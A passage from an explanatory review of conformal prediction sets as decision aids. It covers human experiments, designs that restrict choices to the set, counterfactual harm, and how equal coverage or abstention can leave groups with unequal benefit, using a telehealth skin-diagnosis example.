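The selected corrupted photographs were also unusually favourable to sets. Because these photographs were not exchangeable with the calibration cases, the 95% guarantee didn't apply. Coverage averaged about 80% across all photographs with the same five kinds of corruption, but 95% on those shown to participants. The top-10 lists contained the right label about 70% of the time in both cases. Sets therefore led the lists by 25 points in the experiment, but by about 10 across all such photographs. The larger lead probably exaggerated how much sets help when conditions change. Zhang and colleagues call for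 further tests in which coverage falls by different amounts.

The experiment also used only 80 photographs, ten for each combination of corruption, difficulty and set length. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between individual photographs, so its uncertainty ranges are too narrow for estimating how people would do with other photographs. An unusual selection of photographs might explain why unaided people did much better on the hard corrupted photographs with longer sets than on those with shorter sets.

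A designer also can't show sets for hard cases and single answers for easy ones using the researchers' definition of easy. They called a photograph easy if the model gave its true label a score of at least about 0.49, and nobody can check this without knowing the true label. The designer could choose by set length instead, which the tool can compute in advance, but that rule would need its own test.

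### What people would pay for each display

After labelling the photographs, participants said how much they would pay to use the same display for another 16 photographs. They could earn up to $8 in that second round, including a bonus of 25 cents for each correct label.

On average, participants offered $1.84 for the top-10 list, $1.78 for the set and $1.70 for the top answer. These amounts are too close to show a preference. Compared with having no prediction, the displays raised earnings by about $0.88, $0.98 and $0.86 respectively, so participants offered roughly twice what the help was worth.

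This result differs from the strong preference for sets in the experiment by Babbar and colleagues. The single answers in that experiment came without scores, and the questions also differed, since participants rated their trust out of ten, which cost them nothing. Neither measure is a good substitute for checking whether decisions improve. In the larger experiment, people valued all the displays about equally, even though people's accuracy on hard photographs varied a lot from one display to another.

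### Why the headlines differ

The trial in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, by Cresswell and colleagues, supports the paper's title, while Zhang and colleagues found that sets helped in some conditions and hurt in others. The results are compatible because the experiments addressed different questions.

| | Babbar and colleagues | Cresswell and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
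|---|---|---|---|
| People in the main comparison | 30 | 450 | 600 |
| Possible answers | 100 | 10 or 20 | 1,000 |
| Alternatives to sets | Top answer | Top-3 list, no help | Top answer, top-10 list, no help |
| Scores shown with the alternatives | No | No | Yes |
| Average set length | About 4 for the whole collection | 1.7 to 2.5 | 3 to 91, depending on the group |
| Accuracy with sets | Same as with the top answer | Higher than with top-3 lists | Slightly higher overall, lower on easy photographs |

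The results of these experiments probably depend most on which display the set is compared with. A set can easily improve on an unranked top-3 list, but it has less to offer over a top answer with a score, which already gives some indication of uncertainty. Compared with that display, the set adds other possible answers but omits the score.

That exchange helps when the top answer is wrong and the person can recognise the right one among the alternatives, but hurts when the top answer is right and the alternatives distract from it. This would explain why sets did well on hard photographs and badly on easy ones in the larger image experiment. It also suggests that sets would have a smaller advantage on the object task if the comparison group had seen the model's top answer.

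Even a poor set drawn from ten emotions is quick to read, but a set drawn from 1,000 labels can have dozens of entries. When people mislabeled ordinary photographs, the set had contained the right label about 60% of the time. The figure was about 80% for the top-10 lists, so long sets are not the only display from which people choose a wrong label when the right one is listed.

These experiments give only weak evidence that longer sets cause worse decisions. On hard ordinary photographs, people were right 74% of the time when sets averaged 8 labels and 53% when they averaged about 52, but these were different photographs, and the ones with longer sets may have been harder for people too. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people with no help also did worse on the cases that produced longer sets. The rerun of the emotion task is better evidence because it changed the length of the sets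 while keeping the task and model the same, but the drop in accuracy was small and uncertain.

The telehealth tool only partly resembles these experiments. With only five possible conditions, its sets would be short, as in the emotion task. But without a set, the doctor would usually see a single diagnosis with a probability, such as "benign mole, 55%", and only Zhang and colleagues tested sets against that kind of display. Some of their sets were short, but people were choosing from 1,000 labels rather than five.

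### The missing comparison with calibrated scores

The theory in the previous section suggests that calibrated scores should be at least as useful as sets for someone minimizing expected loss. A good test would compare a set with a calibrated score from the same model on the same cases. I have not found such a trial, though one may exist.

The ordinary photographs in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues come closest to a comparison of sets with well-calibrated scores. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as well calibrated on these photographs, but the figures they cite show its accuracy, not how well its scores matched that accuracy. People did about equally well with either display, at 74% accuracy with the top answer and its score and 73% with the set, though each person saw only four ordinary photographs. The scores were less reliable on the corrupted photographs, so sets may have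 had an advantage there partly because the scores were poor. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing sets with recalibrated scores in future work.

More recent work on scores has not filled this gap. Li and Steyvers, for example, compared four versions of a confidence score with each other but not with sets. In 2025, after the main experiments had appeared, Hullman and colleagues still described the value of sets for human decisions as "elusive".

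A trial could also show the set with scores, such as "benign mole 55%, melanoma 25%", so that people see the alternatives and their relative likelihoods. Researchers would need to test the set alone and the score alone too, to find out whether the combination helps or just takes longer to read.

### Tests with doctors and other medical experts

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Experts might use sets better because they can rule out wrong answers more easily, or find them less useful because they already know the likely alternatives.

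Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, had 62 cardiologists interpret electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single diagnosis as advice and the other a set of possible diagnoses. Cardiologists who received sets were more accurate, especially in complex cases (d = 0.53). The benefit was also large for those with less than ten years of experience (d = 0.67).

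This is the most relevant evidence for the telehealth doctor because it involves specialists and a medical decision. It also fits the image experiments, where sets helped most when cases were hard. An effect size of 0.53 means the average cardiologist with sets would outscore about 70% of those with single diagnoses, if scores follow a bell curve.

The evidence is limited. Assuming equal groups, each had 31 cardiologists, and the true effect in complex cases could plausibly range from almost nothing to about twice the reported figure. The study also used a "Wizard-of-Oz" design, in which researchers stage advice that participants believe comes from a working system, so the result depends on how the researchers prepared that advice. If the sets contained the right diagnosis in many cases where the single answer was wrong, the cardiologists with sets had more useful information, as in the first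 experiment by Babbar and colleagues.

Folgado and colleagues also gave cardiologists written explanations of the advice. Explanations specific to the case improved accuracy further (d = 0.62), by about as much as showing sets did. A hospital that can write good explanations might therefore gain as much from adding them as from switching to sets. The comparison doesn't establish whether sets would work better than a single diagnosis with a calibrated score.

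Real conformal sets may also look less sensible to experts than staged ones. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely classes too. The study didn't test whether this affected decisions, but a doctor who keeps seeing implausible diagnoses might stop taking the sets seriously, even if their coverage is exactly as stated.

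There is also weak evidence that experts accept wrong predictions even when they see a measure of uncertainty. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score, and asked them to rate how far they agreed with the prediction. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with these in 12 of 30 responses.

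Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. That may be right, but three of the six wrong predictions came with low uncertainty, so an expert who agreed with one of them may have been following the score rather than ignoring it. The total of 12 combines these cases with those where the uncertainty score was correctly high, so we can't tell from it whether experts were following the score or ignoring it.

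The score measured how badly a second network reconstructed the image from the features the classifier had used, with more weight on the features that mattered most for the prediction. A high score suggests that the prediction may be wrong, but the score isn't a calibrated probability, so the expert can't infer from it how often predictions with that score are wrong.

After recording their agreement, the experts saw which parts of the image contributed most to the uncertainty. This tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and in four responses the expert became more confident in the wrong answer.

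The experts didn't give their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, so some of the 12 agreements may have been mistakes they would have made anyway. The study also had no group without uncertainty scores, so it can't show whether seeing the scores made experts more or less likely to agree with wrong predictions. The sample, five people answering nine questions, was also too small to determine this.

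## Allowing the person to choose only from the set

In the experiments described so far, people could ignore the set, so they still had to judge when to trust it. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose removing that judgement with a system that shows a conformal set and accepts only an answer from it. If the skin tool lists "benign mole, melanoma", the doctor has to pick one of the two.

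A doctor who must choose from the set has fewer wrong answers to pick from when it contains the true condition, but is certain to be wrong when it doesn't. The designer controls the balance between these effects through α, the permitted rate at which sets omit the true condition.

### How short the sets should be

If no sets are empty, the person's accuracy is

coverage × share of right choices when the set contains the true answer.

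A higher α lowers the first number and usually raises the second. The figures below are invented. They describe a doctor who is right 70% of the time alone and a model whose top answer is right 80% of the time.

| Coverage | Average conditions in the set | Doctor right when the set contains the truth | Doctor right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 98% | 2.9 | 84% | 82% |
| 95% | 2.1 | 92% | 87% |
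| 90% | 1.5 | 96% | 86% |
| 80% | 1 | 100% | 80% |

In the first row the tool lists every option, so the doctor is as accurate as without it. In the last row the tool leaves only one option, so the doctor is as accurate as the model. Somewhere between these rows, the doctor can be more accurate than either the model or the doctor alone. In simulations, Straitouri and colleagues found that as α increased, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. More skilled people did best with longer sets, presumably because they had less to gain from having options removed.

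To find the best α, the designer has to predict how often the doctor will pick the right answer from any given set. Straitouri and colleagues estimate this from the doctor's past answers without the tool. Suppose that when a photograph shows melanoma, the doctor says melanoma 60% of the time, benign mole 25%, seborrhoeic keratosis 10%, basal cell carcinoma 4% and wart 1%. The method rescales these shares to the conditions in the set:

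- From "benign mole, melanoma", the doctor picks melanoma 60/(60 + 25) = 71% of the time.
- From "melanoma, wart", the doctor picks melanoma 60/(60 + 1) = 98% of the time.

With 99 calibration cases there are only 99 possible thresholds, so the designer can calculate the doctor's expected accuracy at each one and choose the best. With 1,200 cases for calibration and another 1,200 for estimating accuracy, the theoretical guarantee is only that accuracy at the chosen threshold is within about 13 percentage points of accuracy at the best one, at 95% confidence. In the simulations, the gap was much smaller.

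The rescaling assumes that the doctor's relative preference between two conditions stays the same whatever else is in the set. Real people may not behave this way. A doctor whose first choice is missing might look at the photograph again and change their mind about how the remaining conditions compare.

Straitouri and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small pictures, each labelled by about 50 people using ten categories. People alone were right 94.7% of the time, and ResNet-110, one of the image models, was right 92.8% of the time. The researchers estimated that a person choosing from that model's sets would be right 98.7% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the best fixed-length list. However, nobody actually used the sets, because the researchers simulated the choices with the same rescaling formula they had used to pick α.

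### A test with 2,751 people

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) then tested the idea on real people. They used 1,200 photographs, distorted with noise, in 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. For each photograph, they worked out every set that a conformal method could produce from their model and a calibration set of 120 photographs. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 online participants, about ten for each pair of photograph and set. This let them calculate people's accuracy at every possible threshold.

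In the strict version, people could choose only from the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let them give a label outside the set. If a set was empty, both versions allowed any label. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model's top answer was right 84.8%.

The strict version produced higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive value of α. This is surprising because people in the lenient version had the same choices and could also pick a label outside the set. They must have left sets that contained the right label more often than they found the right label outside the set.

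Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez support this explanation with a count from the lenient version. Fewer people answered correctly when the set lacked the true label than answered incorrectly when the set contained it. This count is weaker evidence than the difference in accuracy between the versions, because the people who answered incorrectly include some who picked a wrong label from within the set, which the strict version would also have allowed.

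The experiment also suited the strict version because participants, as in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, had no information that the model lacked, and so had little reason to overrule a set. A doctor who has heard that a mole is bleeding has much more reason to overrule one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that the study covers only one task and no domain experts. It still cost £7,150, and a version with doctors would cost far more.

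### Do shorter sets really make choosing easier?

The design depends on a condition that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call interventional monotonicity. Under this condition, removing wrong labels from a set that contains the true answer never lowers people's average chance of answering correctly.

They tested the assumption by sorting the photographs into five levels of difficulty and comparing accuracy across set sizes. People were more accurate with smaller sets, except on the easiest photographs, which they nearly always got right anyway. The pattern held for both the more and the less competent half of participants. Ten answers per pairing were too few to check individual photographs, so the assumption could still fail for some of them.

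A stronger assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, concerns a single choice by one person. If you pick the right label from a set of five, you would also have picked it from any subset that still contained it. Nobody can test this, because once you have labeled a photograph, you can't see it for the first time again with a different set.

The stronger assumption speeds up the search for the best α because each answer gives information about many thresholds. A right answer from a set of five counts as right for every threshold that gives a smaller set containing the true label, and a wrong answer counts as wrong for every threshold that gives a larger set. With 120 thresholds, the designer needs about seven answers, instead of 120, to learn something about all of them. This method learns from real choices, needs no formula for the person's skill, and found a better threshold than the earlier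 method. When the researchers scrambled the answers to break the assumption on every photograph, accuracy at the threshold found by one version of the search was only 3.8% below the best available.

### Sets built around a person's mistakes

Conformal sets are not generally the sets that make people most accurate. A conformal method usually adds labels in order of the model's scores, regardless of which labels the person confuses. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that is easy to apply to the skin tool.

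Suppose the true probabilities for a photograph are 0.40 for benign mole, 0.35 for melanoma and 0.25 for wart. The doctor never confuses melanoma with wart but calls either one a benign mole 40% of the time. When the patient has a benign mole, the doctor picks one of the three at random.

| Set | Chance that the doctor is right |
|---|---|
| Benign mole | 40% |
| Benign mole, melanoma | 41% |
| Benign mole, melanoma, wart | 49% |
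| Melanoma, wart | 60% |

A conformal method that follows the model's ranking can produce only the first three sets. The best set leaves out benign mole, the most likely condition, because including it confuses the doctor more than it helps. But since the doctor must choose from the set, every patient with a benign mole gets a wrong diagnosis.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. Even getting reasonably close to the best set is hard in the worst case. The proof represents each label as a point in a network and links two points if the person never confuses their labels. Finding the best set then amounts to finding the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, a problem known to be hard.

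This hardly matters for the skin tool, since five conditions form only 31 non-empty sets and a computer can try them all. With 100 conditions there are about 10^30. For longer lists, De Toni and colleagues propose a greedy method, which makes the best single addition at each step:

1. Take the model's k highest-scoring labels, starting with k = 1.
2. Build a set from them one label at a time, always adding the label that most improves the person's estimated accuracy, until all k are in.
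3. Repeat for every k, and show the best set found at any point.

The greedy search evaluates every set that a conformal method could produce from the same ranking, so its result is at least as good by the same estimate. In simulations on the 16-category photographs, it did as well as trying every set. At the noise level used in the study of 2,751 people, the simulated person was right 92.5% of the time with greedy sets and 91.9% with the best conformal ones. On the noisiest photographs, the figures were 87.4% and 86.0%.

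These gains are small and probably overstated, because the greedy method had access to the exact formula that generated the simulated choices. When De Toni and colleagues compared this kind of simulation with the real answers from the earlier study, it followed the same trend but overestimated people's accuracy. The greedy method's advantage was larger in artificial tasks with a weak decision maker. With a model that was right 70% of the time and a simulated person who was right 38% of the time alone, greedy sets raised accuracy to 78% and the best conformal sets to 73%.

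### What happens to the coverage claim

Designers who tune sets for human accuracy make them less attractive as an honest display of uncertainty. Even the original method loses the standard conformal guarantee, because the designer uses the calibration set to choose α. Straitouri and colleagues found that the best α varied little across calibration sets, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the sets keep their stated coverage.

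The greedy method has no coverage target. On the 16-category photographs this made no visible difference, and greedy and conformal sets both had 96.2% coverage at the main noise level. But in one artificial task with a weak model, greedy sets contained the true label only 50% of the time, compared with 64% for the best conformal sets, even though the simulated person was slightly more accurate with the greedy sets.

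An auditor can still count misses, and a designer can still measure coverage on fresh cases and state an upper bound on the miss rate, as with an abstention rule. But while an ordinary conformal set leaves out a condition because the model gave it a low score, a greedy set may leave one out because this doctor tends to choose it wrongly. To rebuild the sets, an auditor would therefore need the doctor's record of past mistakes as well as the model's scores. The claim that matters most to the hospital, that doctors are more accurate with the tool, now depends on who the doctors are, so a change of staff could make it false.

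When the person can choose only from the set, coverage is also a ceiling on their accuracy, at least when no sets are empty. A hospital that requires its doctors to choose from 90% sets accepts that they will be wrong for at least roughly one patient in ten, however good they are.

### Making people wrong who would have been right

Some of those patients would have received the right diagnosis without the tool. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm, meaning that the person deciding would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. A tool can cause this harm even while raising overall accuracy. For example, if a doctor diagnosed 1,000 past patients alone, we can work out which sets the tool would have shown.

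| | Set contains the truth | Set omits the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was right alone | 730 | 30 |
| Doctor was wrong alone | 220 | 20 |

If counterfactual monotonicity holds, the doctor would still get the 730 right, because shortening the list can't turn those right choices into wrong ones. The restriction then harms exactly the 30 patients in the top right cell, or 3%. If the shorter lists also corrected 150 of the 220 mistakes, accuracy would rise from 76% to 88%. But the 150 patients helped would be different people from the 30 harmed, and a hospital may think it owes something to those 30.

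Before anyone uses the tool, the designer can limit the harm with a method called conformal risk control, which needs only past cases with the true answers and the decisions people made alone. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the same calculation to limit wrong answers from a language model. Here it counts the patients whom the doctor diagnosed correctly alone but whose set omits the true diagnosis. With 1,000 cases and a 2% limit, the designer picks the shortest sets that harm at most 19 patients. The sets in the table harm 30, so the designer has to lengthen them.

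This relies on the untestable assumption. If we make only the testable one, smaller sets can't raise the doctor's average error rate, but the errors may fall on different patients. Among the 950 patients whose sets contain the truth, the doctor could make up to 220 errors, all on patients they would have got right alone. The harm could then be anywhere from 3% to 25%. Straitouri and colleagues concede that this gap is often large, and such a loose limit wouldn't reassure many hospitals.

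On the 16-category photographs, every system that restricted choice at all caused some harm. On the noisier photographs, the threshold with the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so a designer would have to choose between maximizing accuracy and staying within the limit. These goals hardly conflicted on less noisy photographs. The definition of harm treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, which a doctor deciding between a wart and a melanoma would not accept.

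Sets that people are free to ignore can cause the same kind of harm. In the small experiment by Babbar and colleagues, people nearly always chose from the set even when it lacked the right answer. Restricting people to the set means they always do so, but it also makes the harm easier to estimate in advance.

### Letting the person propose the first set

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, from October 2025, reverses the order. The person first proposes a set of plausible answers, and the system then removes some and adds others. The system uses one threshold for answers the person proposed and another for the rest.

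Suppose the doctor proposes "benign mole" and "wart" from the telehealth photograph. The system keeps a proposed condition if the model scores it at least 0.05 and adds any other condition scored at least 0.20. It keeps benign mole (0.55), drops wart (0.02) and adds melanoma (0.25).

Each threshold has its own guarantee. The designer might require the system to keep the true answer in at least 98% of cases where the doctor proposed it, and to add it in at least 70% of cases where the doctor missed it. If the doctor's own sets contain the truth 90% of the time, the final sets contain it at least 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 95% of the time. An auditor can check each rate separately with a log of what the doctor proposed.

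This design addresses the loss of the doctor's private knowledge more directly than the others, because a doctor who has heard about the bleeding can put melanoma in the set, and the system will rarely remove it if it is the correct diagnosis. But the guarantee covers only the final set, and the doctor may still choose badly from it. The guarantee also assumes that the doctor keeps proposing sets in the same way. A doctor who learns that the system will add forgotten diagnoses may start proposing fewer. The researchers call this human-to-AI adaptation and offer an online version of the method to handle it.

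### Several experts, and decisions in sequence

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extends restricted choice from one expert to several. Each expert gives a first answer, and the system selects the experts who seem most reliable for that case. Those experts then choose again from a conformal set, and the majority answer becomes the final one. In simulations with five experts on CIFAR-10H, this method was right 98.1% to 98.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 96.6% to 97.7% for the original method with one expert.

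Most of that improvement may come from having five experts. An earlier method that combined several experts with the model without restricting their choices reached 97.2% to 97.9%. Paat and Shen set α at 0.1% or lower, so their sets almost never excluded the true label but were large, with about four to six of the ten labels in the experiments with one model. They also assume that experts make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for doctors who trained together.

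*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) applies the idea to a game in which people try to stop a wildfire from spreading through a forest. The system narrows the actions a player can take, rather than the possible diagnoses. The researchers first trained an AI agent to play the game by itself. They penalized it one point for each forest tile that caught fire in a step, and discounted later losses by 1% per step. They then compared the agent with simpler strategies on 200 test games.

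As the title indicates, narrowing the choices improved people's play. Restricted choice may suit a game like this better than it suits diagnosis, since several actions can be nearly as good as the best one and leaving one out need not do much harm. But the game also gives an auditor no obvious true answer to look for in each set, so the natural check is how much forest people save.

### Who is responsible for a forced answer?

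One objection is that professionals should not have to give an answer they believe is wrong. If a doctor is convinced that a patient has a melanoma and the tool offers only "benign mole" and "wart", the doctor must record a diagnosis they believe is wrong or stop using the tool. It is also unclear who is responsible for an error when the set leaves out the right answer. The doctor made the final choice, but the designer restricted the options, knowing roughly how often this would exclude the right one.

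The designers, Straitouri and colleagues, reply that experts already work with systems that limit them. They point out that aircraft restrict what pilots can do in normal flight, and add that an expert should still be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because an aircraft's limits are meant to block dangerous actions, whereas a prediction set blocks the correct answer at a rate the designer has chosen. An off switch also means that the doctor again has to judge when the tool is wrong, which the design was meant to avoid. "Other" was in effect an off switch for a single photograph, and people did worse when they had it. A switch that takes some effort, such as a written reason or a second opinion, might discourage careless use and still let a doctor act on strong evidence. It would also partly settle who is responsible, since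 there would be a record of who overruled whom. The study of 2,751 people compared only an effortless "Other" option with no such option, so it did not test this kind of switch.

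## Why equal coverage does not give groups equal benefit

The accuracy figures in the last two sections are averages over all cases. A tool could produce the same averages by helping doctors a great deal with younger patients and hardly at all with older ones. To prevent this, researchers proposed giving every group sets with the same coverage, but the benefits became less equal when people used such sets to make decisions.

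### The case for equal coverage

In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed that prediction sets have the same coverage for every protected group, such as each race or sex. They wanted decision makers to get an equally reliable account of the uncertainty for everyone and then decide for themselves what to do about it. Their method finds a separate threshold for each group, as described earlier for men and women.

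One study used survey data on 15,656 Americans to compare a single threshold with separate thresholds for white and non-white people. A model predicted how much medical care each person used, and each prediction set was a range of values. With a single threshold, every range was 2.91 units long (on a logarithmic scale) and contained the true value for 92% of non-white people but only 87% of white people. Separate thresholds brought both figures to 90%, but the ranges averaged 3.15 units for white people and 2.74 for non-white people.

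Romano and colleagues expected some critics to call the unequal lengths unfair. They replied that longer ranges reveal where the model predicts badly, which may prompt someone to collect better data, and that hiding the difference would be worse. This is a good reason to look at the lengths, but it doesn't show that people make equally good decisions for both groups.

### What happened when people used the sets

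Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this with 600 online participants. The three tasks were naming the occupation of someone in a photograph shown for one second (20 options), naming the occupation described in a short biography (10 options), and recognising the emotion in an actor's voice (8 options). The study grouped the people in the photographs by apparent age, and those in the biographies and recordings by gender.

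Each task had four arms of 50 people. One arm got no help. The other three got ordinary conformal sets with a single threshold, equal-coverage sets with a threshold for each group, or "average-k" sets, which come from a non-conformal method that fixes the average set length. All the sets had a coverage target of 90%, which was shown on screen. Participants did 20 practice cases and 50 real ones, and saw the correct answer after each.

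The table shows how each kind of set affected accuracy, as an odds ratio adjusted for case difficulty. A ratio of 1.34 means that the odds of a right answer were 34% higher than with no help, which would take someone from 70% accuracy to 76%. A ratio below 1 means that people did worse with the sets.

| Task and group | Ordinary sets | Equal-coverage sets | Average-k sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: under 25 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
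| Photographs: 25 to 65 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Photographs: over 65 | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Photographs: age unclear | 1.06 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Biographies: women | 1.46 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Biographies: men | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Voices: women | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Voices: men | 1.36 | 1.12 | 1.30 |

Ordinary sets already helped some groups more than others on the photograph and biography tasks, but not on the voice task. Equalising coverage made the benefit less equal on all three. The largest odds ratio divided by the smallest rose from 1.26 to 1.51 for photographs, from 1.12 to 1.33 for biographies and from 1.01 to 1.28 for voices. On the biographies, the advantage also switched from men to women.

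The individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed people over 65, so each arm produced about 160 answers for that group, and the apparent harm to it could easily be due to chance. Random variation also inflates the ratio of largest to smallest, because that ratio can never be below 1. The paper reports the ratio without testing whether chance could explain the difference between arms. But the researchers preregistered their prediction, and the results of all three tasks matched it, so the direction of the effect is fairly convincing.

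### Longer sets for the group the model knows least

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, rebuilt the sets and compared them by group. Separate thresholds raised coverage for photographs of older people from 85% to 89%, but the average set grew from 2.9 occupations to 4.3, and the share of singletons (sets with only one occupation) fell from 19% to zero. For photographs of younger people, coverage fell from 95% to 92%, but the share of singletons rose from 50% to 67%. The earlier trial comparing sets with lists of three had found that singletons helped participants most.

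Suppose a version of the skin tool distinguishes 20 conditions and works better on younger patients. Without the tool, the doctor is right 70% of the time for both age groups. With it, the doctor always chooses a diagnosis from the set.

| Sets | Patients | Coverage | Average conditions in the set | Doctor right when the set contains the truth | Doctor right overall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
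| Ordinary | Younger | 94% | 1.6 | 88% | 83% | 13 points |
| Ordinary | Older | 86% | 2.2 | 85% | 73% | 3 points |
| Equal coverage | Younger | 90% | 1.3 | 93% | 84% | 14 points |
| Equal coverage | Older | 90% | 3.5 | 79% | 71% | 1 point |
| Equal length | Younger | 96% | 1.8 | 87% | 84% | 14 points |
| Equal length | Older | 84% | 1.8 | 87% | 73% | 3 points |

With equal coverage, the sets include the true condition for four more of every 100 older patients. But the doctor must choose from a longer list for nearly all of them, and the extra mistakes this causes outweigh the benefit.

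The difference in benefit depends on how well the doctor chooses from the set. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) simulated two extreme kinds of user. One always recognises the right answer if it is in the set, so their accuracy equals the coverage. The other picks from the set at random, so their chance of being right is one divided by the size of the set if it contains the answer, and zero otherwise. In the skin example, equal coverage would give the first user the same accuracy for both age groups, while the second would do much worse for older patients.

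The trial participants were members of the public, who presumably fell between these extremes. Specialists may be closer to the first, in which case equal coverage would be fairer for them than the trial suggests, but nobody appears to have tested this. Some sets would be too large even for a specialist to use well. When Ding and colleagues required 90% coverage for each of 1,081 plant species, many of them with few calibration photographs, the sets averaged 780 species.

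### Would equal lengths be fairer?

Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving each group sets of the same average length, or the same share of single-answer sets, instead of the same coverage. They found that differences in benefit between groups tracked differences in set length much more closely than differences in coverage. But they did not test a condition designed to equalise lengths, and they chose which groups to compare after seeing which had gained most and least.

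On the biographies, the average-k sets happened to be almost the same size for men and women, differing by only 0.01 labels. The benefits were still unequal, with a ratio of 1.34, about the same as with equal coverage.

Liu and colleagues used language models in place of people to test more methods on the same three tasks and a fourth, predicting income brackets for five racial groups. One method, backward conformal prediction, limits set length and lets the coverage level vary, which made average lengths almost identical across groups. The table shows how much larger the biggest benefit was than the smallest, again measured by odds ratios, and the average gain in accuracy.

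| Task | Ordinary sets | Equal-coverage sets | Nearly equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9%, 2.9 points | 38%, 3.0 points | 9%, 1.5 points |
| Biographies | 7%, 1.8 points | 8%, 2.0 points | 0.3%, 0.5 points |
| Voices | 11%, 23.2 points | 79%, 23.5 points | 17%, 18.1 points |
| Income | 19%, 5.7 points | 18%, 0.2 points | 20%, 0.3 points |

The biographies were the only task where sets of nearly equal length were clearly fairer than ordinary sets, and their average gain was smaller on every task. The method produced no single-label sets in the three tasks taken from the human trial, so part of its fairness came from helping everyone less.

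Liu and colleagues prefer a different method that clusters labels of similar difficulty and finds a threshold for each cluster, regardless of the person's age, gender or race. It kept more of the benefit than backward conformal prediction on all four tasks. Compared with ordinary sets, it was fairer on biographies (2%) and income (7%) but slightly less fair on photographs (14%) and voices (12%).

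These results are weak evidence about people. In the first analysis of the biographies, ordinary sets looked less fair than equal-coverage sets (27% against 10%), the opposite of the human result. The researchers then adjusted for how often the language model chose an answer from the set, and the order reversed. They did this partly because language models follow sets very closely, and a further check left the rankings unchanged on the three tasks where it worked. But they also chose the adjustment partly because it reproduced the human finding, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The adjustment could also remove some of the effect they wanted to measure, because how often a user follows a set may be part of how the set helps.

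Equal set lengths also hide a difference in reliability. In the skin example, the sets for older patients look as precise as those for younger ones, but they omit the true condition 16% of the time instead of 4%. A display that showed "90%" beside both would be right on average but misleading for each group. The underlying problem is that the model is less accurate for older patients. Moving thresholds can't fix that, but better data on older patients might.

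### One abstention threshold, unequal errors

Abstention has a similar problem. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five image and text datasets in which models rely on misleading cues. In one, a model looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

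As the systems abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five collections. Accuracy for the worst-performing group showed mixed results on three, including the X-rays, and fell on a fourth, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs. On the fifth, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the worst-performing group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the system answered half of all cases. But the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

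To explain this, Jones and colleagues use the margin, which is the model's confidence in an answer, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. Zero means that the model is completely unsure. With a cut-off t, the system answers correctly when the margin is at least t, answers wrongly when it is at most −t, and abstains in between. A group's accuracy on answered cases is therefore

P(margin ≥ t) / [P(margin ≥ t) + P(margin ≤ −t)].

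Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 1, 0.25 and −0.25. A cut-off of 1 then gives these results:

| Group | Accuracy with no abstention | Answer rate | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Weak | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| Very weak | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The two weaker groups get fewer answers, and those answers are more often wrong. In the very weak group, abstention removes right answers faster than wrong ones, because the model is most confident when it is mistaken. Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, raising the confidence cut-off raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

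They also retrained the models to reduce the worst-off group's error instead of the average error. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group, at much more similar rates. This supports fixing the model before adjusting its display, but the retraining requires knowing which group each training case belongs to.

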